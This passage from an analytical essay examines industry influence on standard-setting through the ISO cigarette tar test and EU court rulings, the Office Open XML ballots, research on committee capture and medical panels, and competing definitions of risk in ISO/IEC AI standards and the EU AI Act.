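| Marlboro Red | 2018 | 10.0 mg | 24.5 mg |
| Karelia S crème | 2023 | 3 mg | 30 mg |
| Texas Red House Blue | 2023 | 10 mg | 19 mg |

In each pair, the brand with the lower official figure produced more tar in the intense test. The Marlboro reversal did not recur in the second round, when Prime yielded 17 mg and Red 28 mg, so a single comparison may be unreliable. But other brands reversed order in that round, and the official ratio of ten to one between Red and Prime fell to about 1.6 to one. The ISO method ranks cigarettes by their yield with the vents open. For a smoker who covers the vents, that ranking is often wrong and nearly always exaggerates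 the differences between brands.

The intense regime has limits too. It blocks every hole for every puff, which some smokers do not do, and it uses a single fixed routine. Only measurements from people can show how much smokers compensate when they switch to a low-tar brand. Baker argued that in the short term they compensate only partly, so they take in somewhat less. If so, the benefit is real but much smaller than a drop from 10 mg to 1 mg suggests.

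A second problem with the defence is that companies and governments used the figures for more than ranking. Companies marketed cigarettes with low readings as "light", "mild" or "ultra-light", and many smokers took these words to mean less harmful. Baker maintained that the industry never advertised such cigarettes as safe. But a 1990 Philip Morris memo objected to a draft ISO standard with a lower limit of 2 mg, because the limit might prevent the company from advertising a product as 1 mg in some countries. In 2000, a meeting sponsored by the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that governments ban the labels and remove the machine figures from packs, and the EU later did both.

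### A ceiling tied to ISO

EU law still uses the machine figures to decide which cigarettes may be sold. Under the Tobacco Products Directive of 2014, a cigarette may emit at most 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. Article 4(1) names an ISO standard for measuring each. A method for ranking cigarettes became a pass-or-fail test, and the EU's legislators are as responsible for that as the industry. The Canadian alternative had existed for more than a decade by 2014.

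Enforcement of the tar limit allows further leeway. DutchNews.nl's *Four in 10 cigarettes break rules on tar and nicotine* (2019) reported that some cigarettes exceeded the limit by almost 30% even under the ISO method. The Dutch product safety regulator, the NVWA, issued no fines, citing its 20% margin of error for tar and nicotine. That margin would not account for an excess of almost 30%.

In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation (Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd) and 14 other organisations asked the NVWA to take off the market any cigarettes that exceeded the limits when smoked as intended. The NVWA refused, and the district court in Rotterdam referred the dispute to the EU's highest court.

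The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive in February 2022, according to its press release *Filter cigarettes* (2022). Article 4(1) refers to the ISO standards in mandatory terms and mentions no other method, so manufacturers must use them. The Rotterdam court had also asked about a WHO treaty that obliges governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests. The judges replied that the treaty does not prohibit all industry participation, and that "the mere fact" of the industry's involvement at ISO could not invalidate the directive.

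That reasoning is sound but limited. Access alone proves little, but the internal papers document much more than participation. However, they date mainly from the 1980s and 1990s, well before the 2014 directive. The judges also declined to assess the directive against scientific studies published after its adoption, so they did not consider the evidence from RIVM's 2018 tests.

The foundation did win one point. The judges held that the ISO standards could not bind the general public because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. If the standards did not bind the foundation, a national court could look for a method that measured emissions from a cigarette "consumed as intended" and strongly protected health.

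In November 2022 the Rotterdam court found that the ISO method failed this test because it took too little account of smokers blocking the filter. The court did not replace it with RIVM's method. DutchNews.nl (2022) quoted the court as saying that the European Commission had to develop a suitable measurement, and that until then there was "no guarantee" that filter cigarettes on sale complied with the rules.

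The case went to appeal and then back to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where this time the foundation lost. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026) lists the Dutch regulator and a government minister on the same side as Philip Morris, BAT and other tobacco companies, with the foundation alone on the other. The judges held that anyone who has had access to the official text of the standards cannot demand a different method just because the EU did not publish them. The foundation had consulted the standards for its own lawsuit, according to *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), an article on the Dutch anti-smoking site TabakNee.

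The ruling did improve access. The EU must make such standards free to everyone and bear the cost itself (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment as clarifying access to harmonised standards generally, and stressed that it did not affect copyright protection. Free access lets a campaign group check a cigarette against the official test, but not change the test.

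### The WHO method and the planned revision

Another international method already exists. WHO asked its Tobacco Laboratory Network (TobLabNet) to develop test procedures, and the first covers intense smoking with the vents blocked. RIVM used it in 2023 to test all filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands. Every brand exceeded the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide, even with an allowance that raised each limit from 10 mg to 12 mg. Only three brands met the nicotine limit.

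RIVM wants the law to adopt the WHO method. If the EU changed the method and kept the 10 mg ceiling, it would outlaw every filter cigarette that RIVM tested. If it also raised the ceiling to 30 mg, almost all of them could stay on sale unchanged, with more realistic tar figures. Manufacturers therefore have a great deal to gain from influencing the choice of either the test or the limit.

The ISO committee is less closed than it was in the 1990s. ISO now lists WHO, the European Commission and an alliance of tobacco-control groups among its non-voting liaisons, alongside CORESTA and two industry associations. The committee's work has also spread to newer products. *AW/40*, BSI's page for the British committee that contributes to the ISO committee's work, includes a proposed test method for nicotine pouches. ISO has had an intense regime since 2018, so the main obstacle to using one in Europe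 is now the directive, which still refers to the older methods.

The European Commission (2026) said in April that it intended to propose revised tobacco rules before the end of the year. TabakNee expects the Dutch health minister to press for a new test, and reports that the ministry and the NVWA accept in principle that the current one is inadequate. The timing is uncertain. In November, El Plural's *La reforma europea del tabaco provoca tensiones al más alto nivel* (2026) reported that the body that reviews the Commission's proposals had questioned the reform's scientific, economic and legal basis. *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*, published by Clearing the Air, a news site critical of the health commissioner, reported that a spokesperson would not commit to publication in December.

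## The Office Open XML ballots at ISO

In 2007 and 2008, Microsoft sought ISO approval for Office Open XML, the format in which Word, Excel and PowerPoint save files. It needed the votes of dozens of countries, whereas the cigarette makers had worked mainly through one committee. Because rival technology companies campaigned on both sides and publicised each other's conduct, much of what happened inside the national committees became public within days.

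### Why approval was worth having

A government that keeps its records in one company's format may have to keep buying that company's software to read them. To address this, Massachusetts proposed in August 2005 that, from January 2007, executive-branch staff could use only applications that saved files in OpenDocument, a rival to Microsoft's format. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Schema Submission Softens Massachusetts' OpenDoc Stance* (2005) reported that the state had excluded Microsoft's format because of legal questions, and that this put Office sales at risk. In 2006 ISO and IEC approved OpenDocument, which ISO (2006) presented as a way to escape dependence on a single software vendor.

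Standards bodies helped decide what counted as "open" when governments bought software. A Commonwealth of Massachusetts policy defines open standards as publicly available specifications "developed by an open community and affirmed by a standards body". A company could get that affirmation by winning a ballot. Helm (2008), in *Office Format Now ISO Standard*, judged that ISO's approval mattered most for sales to government agencies, because it weakened the case for OpenOffice.org, a competitor that used OpenDocument.

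Microsoft may not have needed ISO's approval in Massachusetts itself. InformationWeek's *Open XML Format To Be Reviewed By Massachusetts IT Unit* reported that the state could not officially declare the format a standard without it. But according to Cover Pages' *Major Revision of Massachusetts Enterprise Technical Reference Model (ETRM)* (2007), the state listed both formats as "Open Formats" from 1 August 2007, a month before the first ISO ballot closed. By then only Ecma, the industry consortium, had approved Microsoft's format. Jason Matusow, Microsoft's director of corporate standards, wrote in Microsoft's *Open XML* that ISO status was not critical for most people, who cared more about price, support and performance. He said the company had sought it because customers, competitors and governments had asked for a standard.

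### Six thousand pages on the fast track

The fast track lets certain outside organisations, including Ecma, skip the working group and submit a finished standard straight to a ballot of national standards bodies. Two Microsoft employees chaired Ecma's committee for the format, whose members included Apple, Intel, BP and the British Library. In December 2006 Ecma published the standard, which was about 6,000 pages long, and sent it to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology.

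*OOXML Appeals* (2008), published by Groklaw, a website that opposed the format, reproduces a July 2008 memo by the heads of ISO and IEC, Alan Bryden and Aharon Amit. According to the memo, national bodies had 30 days to report contradictions with existing standards, and 20 replied. The rules allowed a meeting to discuss such complaints, but the officials in charge went straight to the five-month ballot and left the problems for later. This gave Microsoft an extreme form of the advantage that comes from writing the first draft.

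### Five votes short, then two to spare

The Office Open XML draft had to pass ISO's usual two tests, one based on the votes of participating members and one on the votes of all national bodies. Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) carries ISO's announcement that the draft had failed both. Seven months later, ISO (2008) announced that it had passed.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
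|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Number needed | 22 | 22 |
| All national bodies against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| Most allowed | 17 | 17 |
| Abstentions, not counted | 18 | 16 |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

Between the two ballot counts, delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with about 3,500 comments, which the organisers had condensed to just over 1,000 issues. Ecma had prepared 1,027 responses. South Africa later calculated that 40 hours of meeting time allowed less than two and a half minutes per response, and it counted 67 that the delegates discussed. Brazil counted 189 that the meeting had addressed in some way, which left 838 for a vote without discussion. National bodies then had 30 days to change their September votes, with the original draft and a list of agreed changes but no final text to work from.

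BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) lists the 24 participating members that voted yes. Seven of them had voted no in September: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Finland, Slovenia, and Trinidad and Tobago had abstained. Kenya, Turkey and Venezuela had voted yes in September but no longer did.

ISO attributed the turnaround to the changes agreed in Geneva. That is plausible for countries that first voted no with detailed objections, but it explains some other switches less well. In Norway, the standards body's management changed the vote to yes although most of its technical committee wanted to keep the no. Thirteen of the committee's 23 members later resigned. In Britain, a group of software users challenged the national body's yes vote in the High Court, which found no arguable breach of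 the body's procedures.

### Eleven countries that upgraded

JTC 1 had 30 participating members when the format entered the fast track and 41 when the first ballot closed. Computerworld's *Critics* listed the newcomers as Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. The committee's secretary, Lisa Rajchel, confirmed that all of them could vote. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer whose firm represented the consortium behind OpenDocument, said that, assuming the newcomers all voted yes, this was the most egregious case he had seen of playing the system for one company.

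Nine of the eleven new participating members voted for Office Open XML in September, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. Without the eleven, only 8 of 22 participating members (36%) would have been in favour, so the newcomers narrowed the defeat.

The eleven new participating members did not decide the second ballot, and the established members that changed sides mattered more. Eight of the eleven voted yes in March. Even on the count least favourable to Microsoft, which removes those eight and keeps every opponent, the format would have had 16 votes out of 24, exactly the two-thirds it needed.

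Critics inferred Microsoft's involvement in the upgrades from the timing and the votes. BetaNews' *ISO defends the positive outcome of the OXML vote* reported that Jim Melton, who edited the ISO standard for the database language SQL, thought a similar surge in the subcommittee for document formats looked like a stacked deck, but stressed that he was accusing nobody. Eight of the eleven countries did not vote in a later ballot of that subcommittee, which suggests that they had joined for a single issue, although nine countries that had opposed Microsoft's format also missed it.

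### The annulled vote in Sweden

The evidence from Sweden is more direct because Microsoft confirmed part of it. The Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) let any organisation join a working group for a fee of 17,000 kronor, or about $2,500 (Krantz, *Hijacked OOXML vote*). The group voted on 27 August (*SIS declares voting invalid*, 2007). It backed the format, with comments, after 23 new members had joined, some as late as the day before (BetaNews, *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain*, 2007).

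FFII, a campaign group that supported OpenDocument, alleged that about 20 of the 23 were Microsoft partners and that the earlier members had been unenthusiastic, according to Linux Magazine's *Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden*. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported that Microsoft had offered "market assistance" to companies that promised to vote yes.

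In another *Open XML* post from Microsoft, Matusow acknowledged that the company's Swedish office had encouraged partners to join. He said one employee had also emailed two partners, telling them they would have to pay their own fees but mentioning marketing activities and extra support. According to Matusow, the employee withdrew the offer within hours and Microsoft told SIS about it. He thought it had no effect on the vote. The Dutch trade magazine Computable described the offer as extra marketing money for partners who voted yes, and reported that a Microsoft manager in Sweden had admitted the incident.

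SIS annulled the vote because it had information that one participant had voted more than once. This was the only reason it gave, according to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007). SIS had no time to hold another vote before the ISO deadline, so Sweden took no side.

The late arrivals, Microsoft's recruitment and the email are well documented, but the claim that Microsoft bought the result remains an allegation. Joining late broke no rule, and the recruits may have wanted the format approved for their own business reasons. Steel companies had recruited voters in a similar way for the conduit vote in 1980, but recruiting was easier at SIS. The fire protection association had required 30 days' membership, while SIS accepted voters overnight, and 23 fees came to less than $60,000. SIS later changed its rules so that members must take part in the work before they can vote.

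A yes vote from Sweden would not have changed the September result. Sweden was not a participating member of JTC 1, so its vote would have counted only in the second test, where it would have reduced the share of votes against from 26.1% to 25.7%.

### The campaign on the other side

IBM sold software that used OpenDocument and had its own commercial reasons to oppose a second standard. Matusow wrote that IBM had called many of the same Swedish firms and urged them to join and vote no. He also pointed out that Google had joined SIS late, and accused the software company Red Hat of joining a US committee simply to vote no. These are a competitor's claims, but there was open lobbying against the format. *DIS 29500 "Office Open XML" Fact Sheet* urged national bodies to vote against it rather than abstain. This made tactical sense because an abstention would not count against the format.

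In the United States, companies from both sides sat on the board that cast the country's vote. Microsoft (2007) listed itself, IBM, Apple, HP, Intel, Oracle and Sony among the members. NIST, the federal standards agency, also had a seat, and thought the government should stay neutral unless serious technical problems proved impossible to resolve. In the board's first round in August 2007, eight members voted for the format, seven voted against and one abstained. Approval needed ten votes, so Microsoft's side had to win over opponents, and the United States eventually voted yes with comments. When a national committee includes large companies on both sides, each has a reason to expose the other's weak arguments, which may never happen in a committee that fills up the day before a vote.

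### Four appeals

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval in May 2008. Bryden and Amit answered their complaints one by one in the July memo.

| Complaint | Raised by | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody held a meeting on contradictions with existing standards | South Africa, Brazil | The rules left this to officials' judgement |
| Delegates in Geneva voted on most responses without discussing them | South Africa, Brazil, Venezuela | The meeting chose that method by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions |
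| No final text appeared within a month of the meeting | All four | Correct, but irrelevant to the decision under appeal |
| Large multinationals dominated the process | South Africa, Venezuela | No breach of the rules; otherwise a matter for national bodies |

The reply about the Geneva vote is partly fair, since no delegation had opposed the method. But delegates chose it after running short of time, and Brazil called it the least bad option. The reply about the final text is harder to defend. It may have been correct under the rules, but countries approved a standard of several thousand pages without seeing the finished version.

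South Africa objected to a voting system in which multinationals could influence many national bodies at once, which resulted in "block-voting". Venezuela made a similar point about companies on both sides of the dispute.

Voting by country works best if each vote reflects a separate national judgement. But a company with many national affiliates can take part in many delegations without breaking any rules, as multinationals now do on a smaller scale in European AI standardisation. ISO replied to critics that its national members are "fully responsible for the way national votes are formed". This leaves nobody responsible for checking whether the same company worked to win many of those votes.

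South Africa proposed requiring countries to participate for a minimum period before they could vote on a fast-track standard. This would have excluded at least the latest upgrades but, as South Africa acknowledged, would not have affected recruitment inside a national committee. Bryden and Amit ruled that such rule changes were outside the scope of the appeal. They accepted that South Africa had made many valid recommendations for the future, but advised the ISO and IEC management boards to stop all four appeals.

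None of the four appeals received the two-thirds support it needed to go further, according to the joint announcement in Updegrove's *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). Updegrove's *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* (2008) gives the IEC board's votes. Confusingly, members voted both on whether to stop each appeal and on whether to continue it. South Africa's appeal did best, with five of 14 votes to continue. Six of the board's 15 members came from countries that had approved the format in March, but they did not vote as a bloc. Britain had approved it but still wanted to hear all four appeals. Sweden supported none of them but recommended a review of the fast-track rules.

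### What the label was worth afterwards

CDRinfo reported that after the March result, Microsoft's head of standards, Tom Robertson, argued that a second approved format made it easier for governments to offer users a choice. In May 2008, Microsoft announced that Office would support OpenDocument, so its customers could use either standard.

InternetNews' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* reports that, after ISO approved Office Open XML, state IT organisations from Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba and Paraguay declared that they would no longer automatically consider an ISO standard for government use. The approval had made the ISO label less valuable to the buyers it was meant to persuade.

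A later review on an EU website, Interoperable Europe's *Open source impeded by incompatibilities and inconsistencies in the Office Open XML*, found three incompatible versions of the standard in use: Ecma's original, a "Transitional" version and a "Strict" one. National bodies had accepted the Transitional version only to give Microsoft time to adopt the Strict one. The review favours OpenDocument, however. Some of the standard's complexity came from the need to represent billions of old Office files faithfully, but ISO had said in September 2007 that if the fast track failed, the format could return under the slower normal rules, with a working group and time to discuss more than a fraction of the responses.

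## Studies that compare many committees

Most of what is known about the boiler, conduit, tobacco and Office Open XML cases came out through lawsuits or watchful rivals. There is no similar record of committees where companies behaved well, or of committees where a company influenced a definition and no competitor noticed. The four cases therefore show that influence happens, but give little idea of how often.

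To find that out, researchers have to compare many committees, proposals or panels. Most of the work described here concerns telecommunications, the internet and medicine, so applying it to AI takes some extrapolation.

### Counting who takes part

Participants are the easiest thing to count. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) covers the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers. About 300 organisations had at least one representative in the W3C's temporary groups, while roughly 21% of its members took part in no group. Earlier researchers had counted who edited W3C standards, who joined groups and who wrote to the mailing lists, and large companies predominated on every measure. The article concludes that those companies' interests "likely shape" web standards.

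That is plausible, but a head count measures only access. A company with forty engineers in a consortium may lose every argument that matters to it, or may have no opinion on most issues. Head counts for the European committee on AI standards have the same limitation. Counting may become easier with StanDat, a new database of international standards that Bjørkholt (2025) presented in *The Politics of International Standardization*.

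### Which proposals win

Weiss and Sirbu (1990) studied what made a committee choose one proposed technology over another. Leiponen (2005), in *Clubs and Standards*, describes their work as one of the first quantitative studies of standard-setting. According to Leiponen's summary, a proposal was more likely to win if large companies backed it and if its backers submitted many technical contributions. Market power among the technology's buyers also had a significant effect. Technical superiority and the number of products already using the technology had no significant effect.

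Leiponen takes this as evidence that standard-setting is political and that large companies tend to dominate it. The finding about company size supports that view, but the finding about contributions is harder to interpret, because a company that submits a lot of technical material may have the most expertise, the most staff or both. Merit may still have mattered despite the result for technical superiority, because merit is much harder to measure than company size, and a poor measure can hide a real effect.

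Fiedler, Larrain and Prufer (2023) describe the evidence as mixed on whether the best technology is adopted. They cite Bekkers and colleagues (2011), who studied "standard-essential" patents, which anyone following a standard has to use. A company's involvement in writing the standard was a better predictor than a patent's technical merit of whether the company would declare that patent essential. But companies make these declarations themselves, so the study partly measures what they chose to claim.

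Companies can also choose which standards body to take a proposal to. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, whose work Leiponen also summarises, found that companies using sponsor-friendly bodies were less likely to have to make concessions to users, such as licensing patents free of charge. A study of a single committee would miss this kind of influence, because the company exercises it before the committee meets.

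### Allies outside the committee

Leiponen studied the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), founded in 1998 to write specifications for mobile networks. Its members also belonged to dozens of smaller industry clubs and consortia. Leiponen found that companies with many connections to other members through these groups had more success with their proposals in 3GPP, even after adjusting for company size, patents, type of business and private alliances.

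Allies in an outside group can agree on a text before the rest of the committee sees it. This may save the committee time, but the proposal may then be so far advanced that small companies struggle to find support for reopening it. National bodies were in much the same position when they received Ecma's finished draft of Office Open XML.

The 2005 study compared companies without following them over time, so it could not separate cause from effect. Outside connections may have made companies influential, or influential companies may have received more invitations. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) used panel data, which follow the same companies over time. Such data can help show whether connections or influence came first, although something else may still have caused both.

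In an earlier working-paper version, Leiponen reported that taking part in outside consortia significantly increased companies' contributions to new specifications. Once a company was central to the technical committees, it could gain further influence through change requests, which are proposals to amend a specification.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than a head count, but it comes from one organisation and measures only whose proposals succeeded, not whether they deserved to. Leiponen also found that most 3GPP members did not join working groups to influence the result. They probably joined to learn what the leading companies were planning. Counting company members may therefore greatly overstate how many companies are trying to change the text.

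### Commercial stakes and delay

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's standards. A working group approves a draft when its chair judges that there is "rough consensus", so objectors can delay a draft even if they are too few to vote it down. Academics and government researchers dominated the early IETF. Between 1993 and 2001, the share of participants from the private sector rose from about 50% to over 80%.

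Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, used this change to test whether commercial stakes slow agreement. Simcoe (2010), the article's manuscript, gives the details. The data cover 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, submitted between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on a group's mailing list with ".com" or ".net" addresses.

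Commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as harder technology or a disorganised chair. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with a second type of IETF document, which offers information or describes an experiment but which the IETF does not endorse as a standard. These documents go through the same review, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them. Harder technology or a disorganised chair should therefore delay both types of document, while commercial conflict should delay only the standards.

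Simcoe found that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation widened the gap between the two types by 7.8 days. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies that the gap grew by 234 days, or nearly eight months. The average standard took 774 days.

Part of that figure comes from faster review of the comparison documents. In the same estimate, each percentage point shortened their review by 3.3 days, so review of the standards slowed by only 4.5 days per point, or 135 days over the period. The other 99 days are what the standards would have saved if their review had sped up as much as that of the comparison documents. The full eight months therefore depends on the two types of document differing only in commercial conflict.

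Simcoe tried several other ways of making the comparison.

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point |
|---|---|
| All published documents in the main sample | 7.8 |
| Only documents with similar measured characteristics | 6.8 |
| Only documents from the same working group | 5.4 |
| Allowing for drafts that changed type during review | 12.3 |
| Standards alone, without comparison documents | 4.2 |

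The size of the effect is uncertain, but all five estimates are positive and statistically significant. The effect was larger for standards close to applications, where companies were launching new products, than for the established protocols underneath. Companies are already selling AI systems while committees define the terms, and Simcoe would expect the most conflict in that situation.

The gap in review time was also about five months wider for drafts with an academic or non-profit author. Simcoe suggests that a company active in several groups can offer a concession in one to win support in another, while a university with a single proposal has little to trade. This result is weaker, because the difference fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group.

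Delay is an indirect measure of influence, since a long argument may improve a standard. Earlier drafts of the article reported that slower standards received more citations, but this may only be because important standards take longer and are cited more.

Internet companies also had a strong reason to agree eventually, because their products had to work together. A developer facing a new safety requirement might prefer no standard, and would then benefit from delay itself, especially because ISO limits projects to 36 months.

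### Panels that redefine diseases

None of these researchers examined definitions directly. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where expert panels decide what counts as a disease. When a panel lowers the threshold for high cholesterol, many more people meet the definition even though their health hasn't changed.

Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, looked for the most recent panel decisions on common conditions in the United States. They found 16 publications on 14 conditions, all proposing changes. Ten widened the definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear.

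Panels widened definitions in several ways. One created the category of "pre-hypertension" for people whose blood pressure had previously counted as normal. Another lowered the thresholds for cholesterol, and a third allowed doctors to diagnose multiple sclerosis from a single scan. The panels cited reasons such as new evidence of future risk or the need for consistent criteria in research. But only six of the 15 panels mentioned possible harms of their changes, and none assessed those harms rigorously.

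On the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had financial ties to drug, device or similar companies, mostly as consultants, paid speakers or recipients of research funding. Those members typically had ties to seven companies. On the 11-member panel that created "pre-hypertension", Merck, Novartis and Bristol-Myers Squibb each had ties to eight members, and all three sold drugs for high blood pressure.

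### Why some sponsors want a wide definition

A drug company gains from a wider disease definition because more people become potential customers. According to *The creation of the health consumer*, expert committees' changes to disease definitions in the 1990s raised the number of potential US cases by 14% for diabetes, 35% for high blood pressure, 42% for overweight and 86% for high cholesterol.

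A regulated company usually has the opposite incentive. If the definition of a "high-risk AI system" grew to cover 86% more systems, developers would have more testing and paperwork but no new customers. So the kind of commercial pressure that widens the definition of "high cholesterol" would tend to narrow the definition of "high-risk".

There are exceptions, such as a firm that sells AI audits, which would benefit from a wide definition of "high-risk". A large developer might benefit too if it can afford to comply and expects smaller rivals to struggle. Companies also want favourable labels to be wide enough to cover their own products, as Microsoft did with "open" formats and cigarette makers did with "light". To predict whether a sponsor will push for a wide or narrow definition, one needs to know whether the label attracts customers or raises the sponsor's costs.

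Either widening or narrowing a definition can improve it. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* notes that earlier diagnosis can improve health, for example by prompting people with high blood pressure to change their habits or take medication. Similarly, narrowing a definition in an AI standard could improve it if the change spares harmless software from expensive tests.

### What financial ties can and cannot prove

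Panel members' ties to companies and wider definitions could appear together even if company money did not influence the panels' decisions. Companies like to hire leading specialists as consultants, and panels want the same specialists for their knowledge. A new drug or test could also lead companies to fund experts in a field and, separately, give a panel a good reason to revise its definition.

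Moynihan and colleagues say that their data do not support a causal claim, because they had no comparison group of panels without ties. Only the diabetes panel declared that its members had no relevant conflicts, and the effect of its changes was unclear.

Their figures do allow a rough comparison between panels with more ties to industry and panels with fewer. The comparison covers the 13 publications for which they calculated the percentage of members with such ties, leaving out the diabetes panel.

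| Members with industry ties | Publications | Widened | Narrowed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% to 100% | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 49% to 83% | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The panels with the most industry ties widened definitions less often, the opposite of what one would expect if more ties simply meant more widening. With so few publications, the difference could easily be due to chance. The figures also don't rule out company influence, because about half the members had ties even on the panel with the fewest in the table, and that may be enough to influence a definition.

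The only panel that narrowed its definition dealt with anaemia in kidney disease. Fifteen of its 17 members had industry ties, including 13 with ties to Amgen, which sold a drug for the condition. The panel nevertheless aligned its definition with the World Health Organization's, so heavy industry ties evidently do not guarantee the result a sponsor would prefer.

Researchers can also compare panels before and after ties change. The US Institute of Medicine recommended in 2009 and 2011 that panels generally exclude people with conflicts of interest. Moynihan and colleagues found that four of six publications from 2012 widened definitions, compared with six of ten earlier ones. But the average share of panel members with ties was 76% in 2012 and 74% before, so this comparison cannot be used to estimate the effect of reducing ties.

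Moynihan and colleagues cite Lurie and colleagues (2006), who found no significant correlation between the financial conflicts of expert advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration and how their committees voted. This is a reason not to assume that paid experts vote for their sponsors. However, an expert who helps write a definition can influence it well before anybody votes.

The cleanest test would randomly decide which panels include experts with industry ties and give every panel the same evidence. If 14 of 20 panels with such experts and 13 of 20 without them widened a definition, the ties would explain very little. If only six of the panels without them widened it, the case for influence would be strong.

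Standards bodies are unlikely to assign committee seats by lottery, but researchers could still partly test whether companies' proposals succeed because of expertise. They could collect the rival wordings that a committee considered and ask independent engineers to rate them without knowing who proposed each one. If company proposals won more often than others with equal ratings, expertise would be a less convincing explanation. Company proposals would be hard to identify at ISO because national bodies submit the comments on a draft, so a sentence written by a company's engineer may reach the committee under a country's name.

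## "AI system" and "risk" in ISO/IEC standards and EU law

The same difficulty affects ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee that writes AI standards for ISO and IEC. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists each officer's national standards body but not their employer. An outsider can see that Ireland supplies the head of the working group on basic terms, but not which companies' engineers sit in it.

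JTC 1, the joint committee that balloted Office Open XML, created SC 42 in 2017. By September 2025, SC 42 had 49 participating members, 26 observing members and more than 800 experts. If all 49 participating members voted on a standard, it would need 33 yes votes. ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022) counted 52 national bodies in total, so membership grew by 23, to 75, in under three years. This growth was gradual, unlike the rush of countries into JTC 1 before the 2007 ballot.

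ANSI, the US national standards body, runs the secretariats of both JTC 1 and SC 42. SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, is also from the United States. ISO lists the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among the committee's non-voting liaisons, alongside industry groups such as MedTech Europe. SC 42 listed involving consumer and societal interests among its challenges for 2024, and expects this to remain a challenge.

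Two ISO/IEC standards matter most here. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines terms such as "training" and "inference" for use in other standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Auditors can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers only how the organisation manages AI, not any particular product.

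### Two meanings of risk

ISO's general risk management standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, so both unexpectedly high and unexpectedly low sales count. ISO/IEC 42001 uses a shortened form of this definition. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

Suppose a small company sells a tool that screens job applications. Each year the tool assesses 10,000 people and wrongly rejects 200 qualified ones because they once took time off work through illness. Few of them find out why. The company estimates that it has a 1% chance each year of losing a lawsuit over this, which would cost it €500,000. It also worries about a server failure, which has a 20% chance of happening each year and would cost it €100,000 in refunds and delay applicants' answers by a day.

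| | Unfair rejections | Server failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost to the company | €5,000 | €20,000 |
| Effect on applicants | 200 people lose a fair chance of a job | A 20% chance of a day's delay |
| Rank by effect on the company's profits | Second | First |
| Rank by probability and severity of harm | First | Second |

The two meanings also differ in which remedies count as reducing risk. If the company got its customers to accept liability for lawsuits, its expected cost from the unfair rejections would fall from €5,000 to zero. By the ISO definition, with profit as the objective, this would remove the risk, even though the tool would still reject the same 200 people.

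This comparison is a little unfair to ISO, because a company can have objectives other than profit. If the hiring company made equal treatment of applicants an objective, the unfair rejections could also rank first under the ISO definition. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to consider the consequences of their AI systems for individuals and societies, and in 2025 SC 42 published guidance on assessing those consequences, ISO/IEC 42005. A certified company therefore can't ignore rejected applicants. But it has a lot of freedom to choose its objectives and how much risk to accept, whereas the Act obliges it to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights whatever its objectives are.

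### Where the ISO meaning came from

ISO 31000 adopted the ISO meaning of risk in 2009 for organisations of every kind, eight years before SC 42, the AI committee, was created. That meaning is therefore not by itself evidence of capture.

Like the Act, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on writing safety standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. ISO therefore already had two definitions when SC 42 began work, one for people who manage organisations and one for people who make dangerous products.

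Once SC 42 had decided to write a management standard, it had little freedom over the wording, because ISO expects all its management standards to share a template and common terms. The more important choice was to write a management standard rather than a safety standard for AI products, so evidence of capture would have to concern that choice. A company memo that recommended the management approach because it kept harm to outsiders in the background would be strong evidence, much like the 1973 memo in the boiler case.

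The committee's public records are unlikely to settle the matter. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), for example, states that resolutions passed unanimously unless otherwise noted, which reveals little about who argued for what beforehand.

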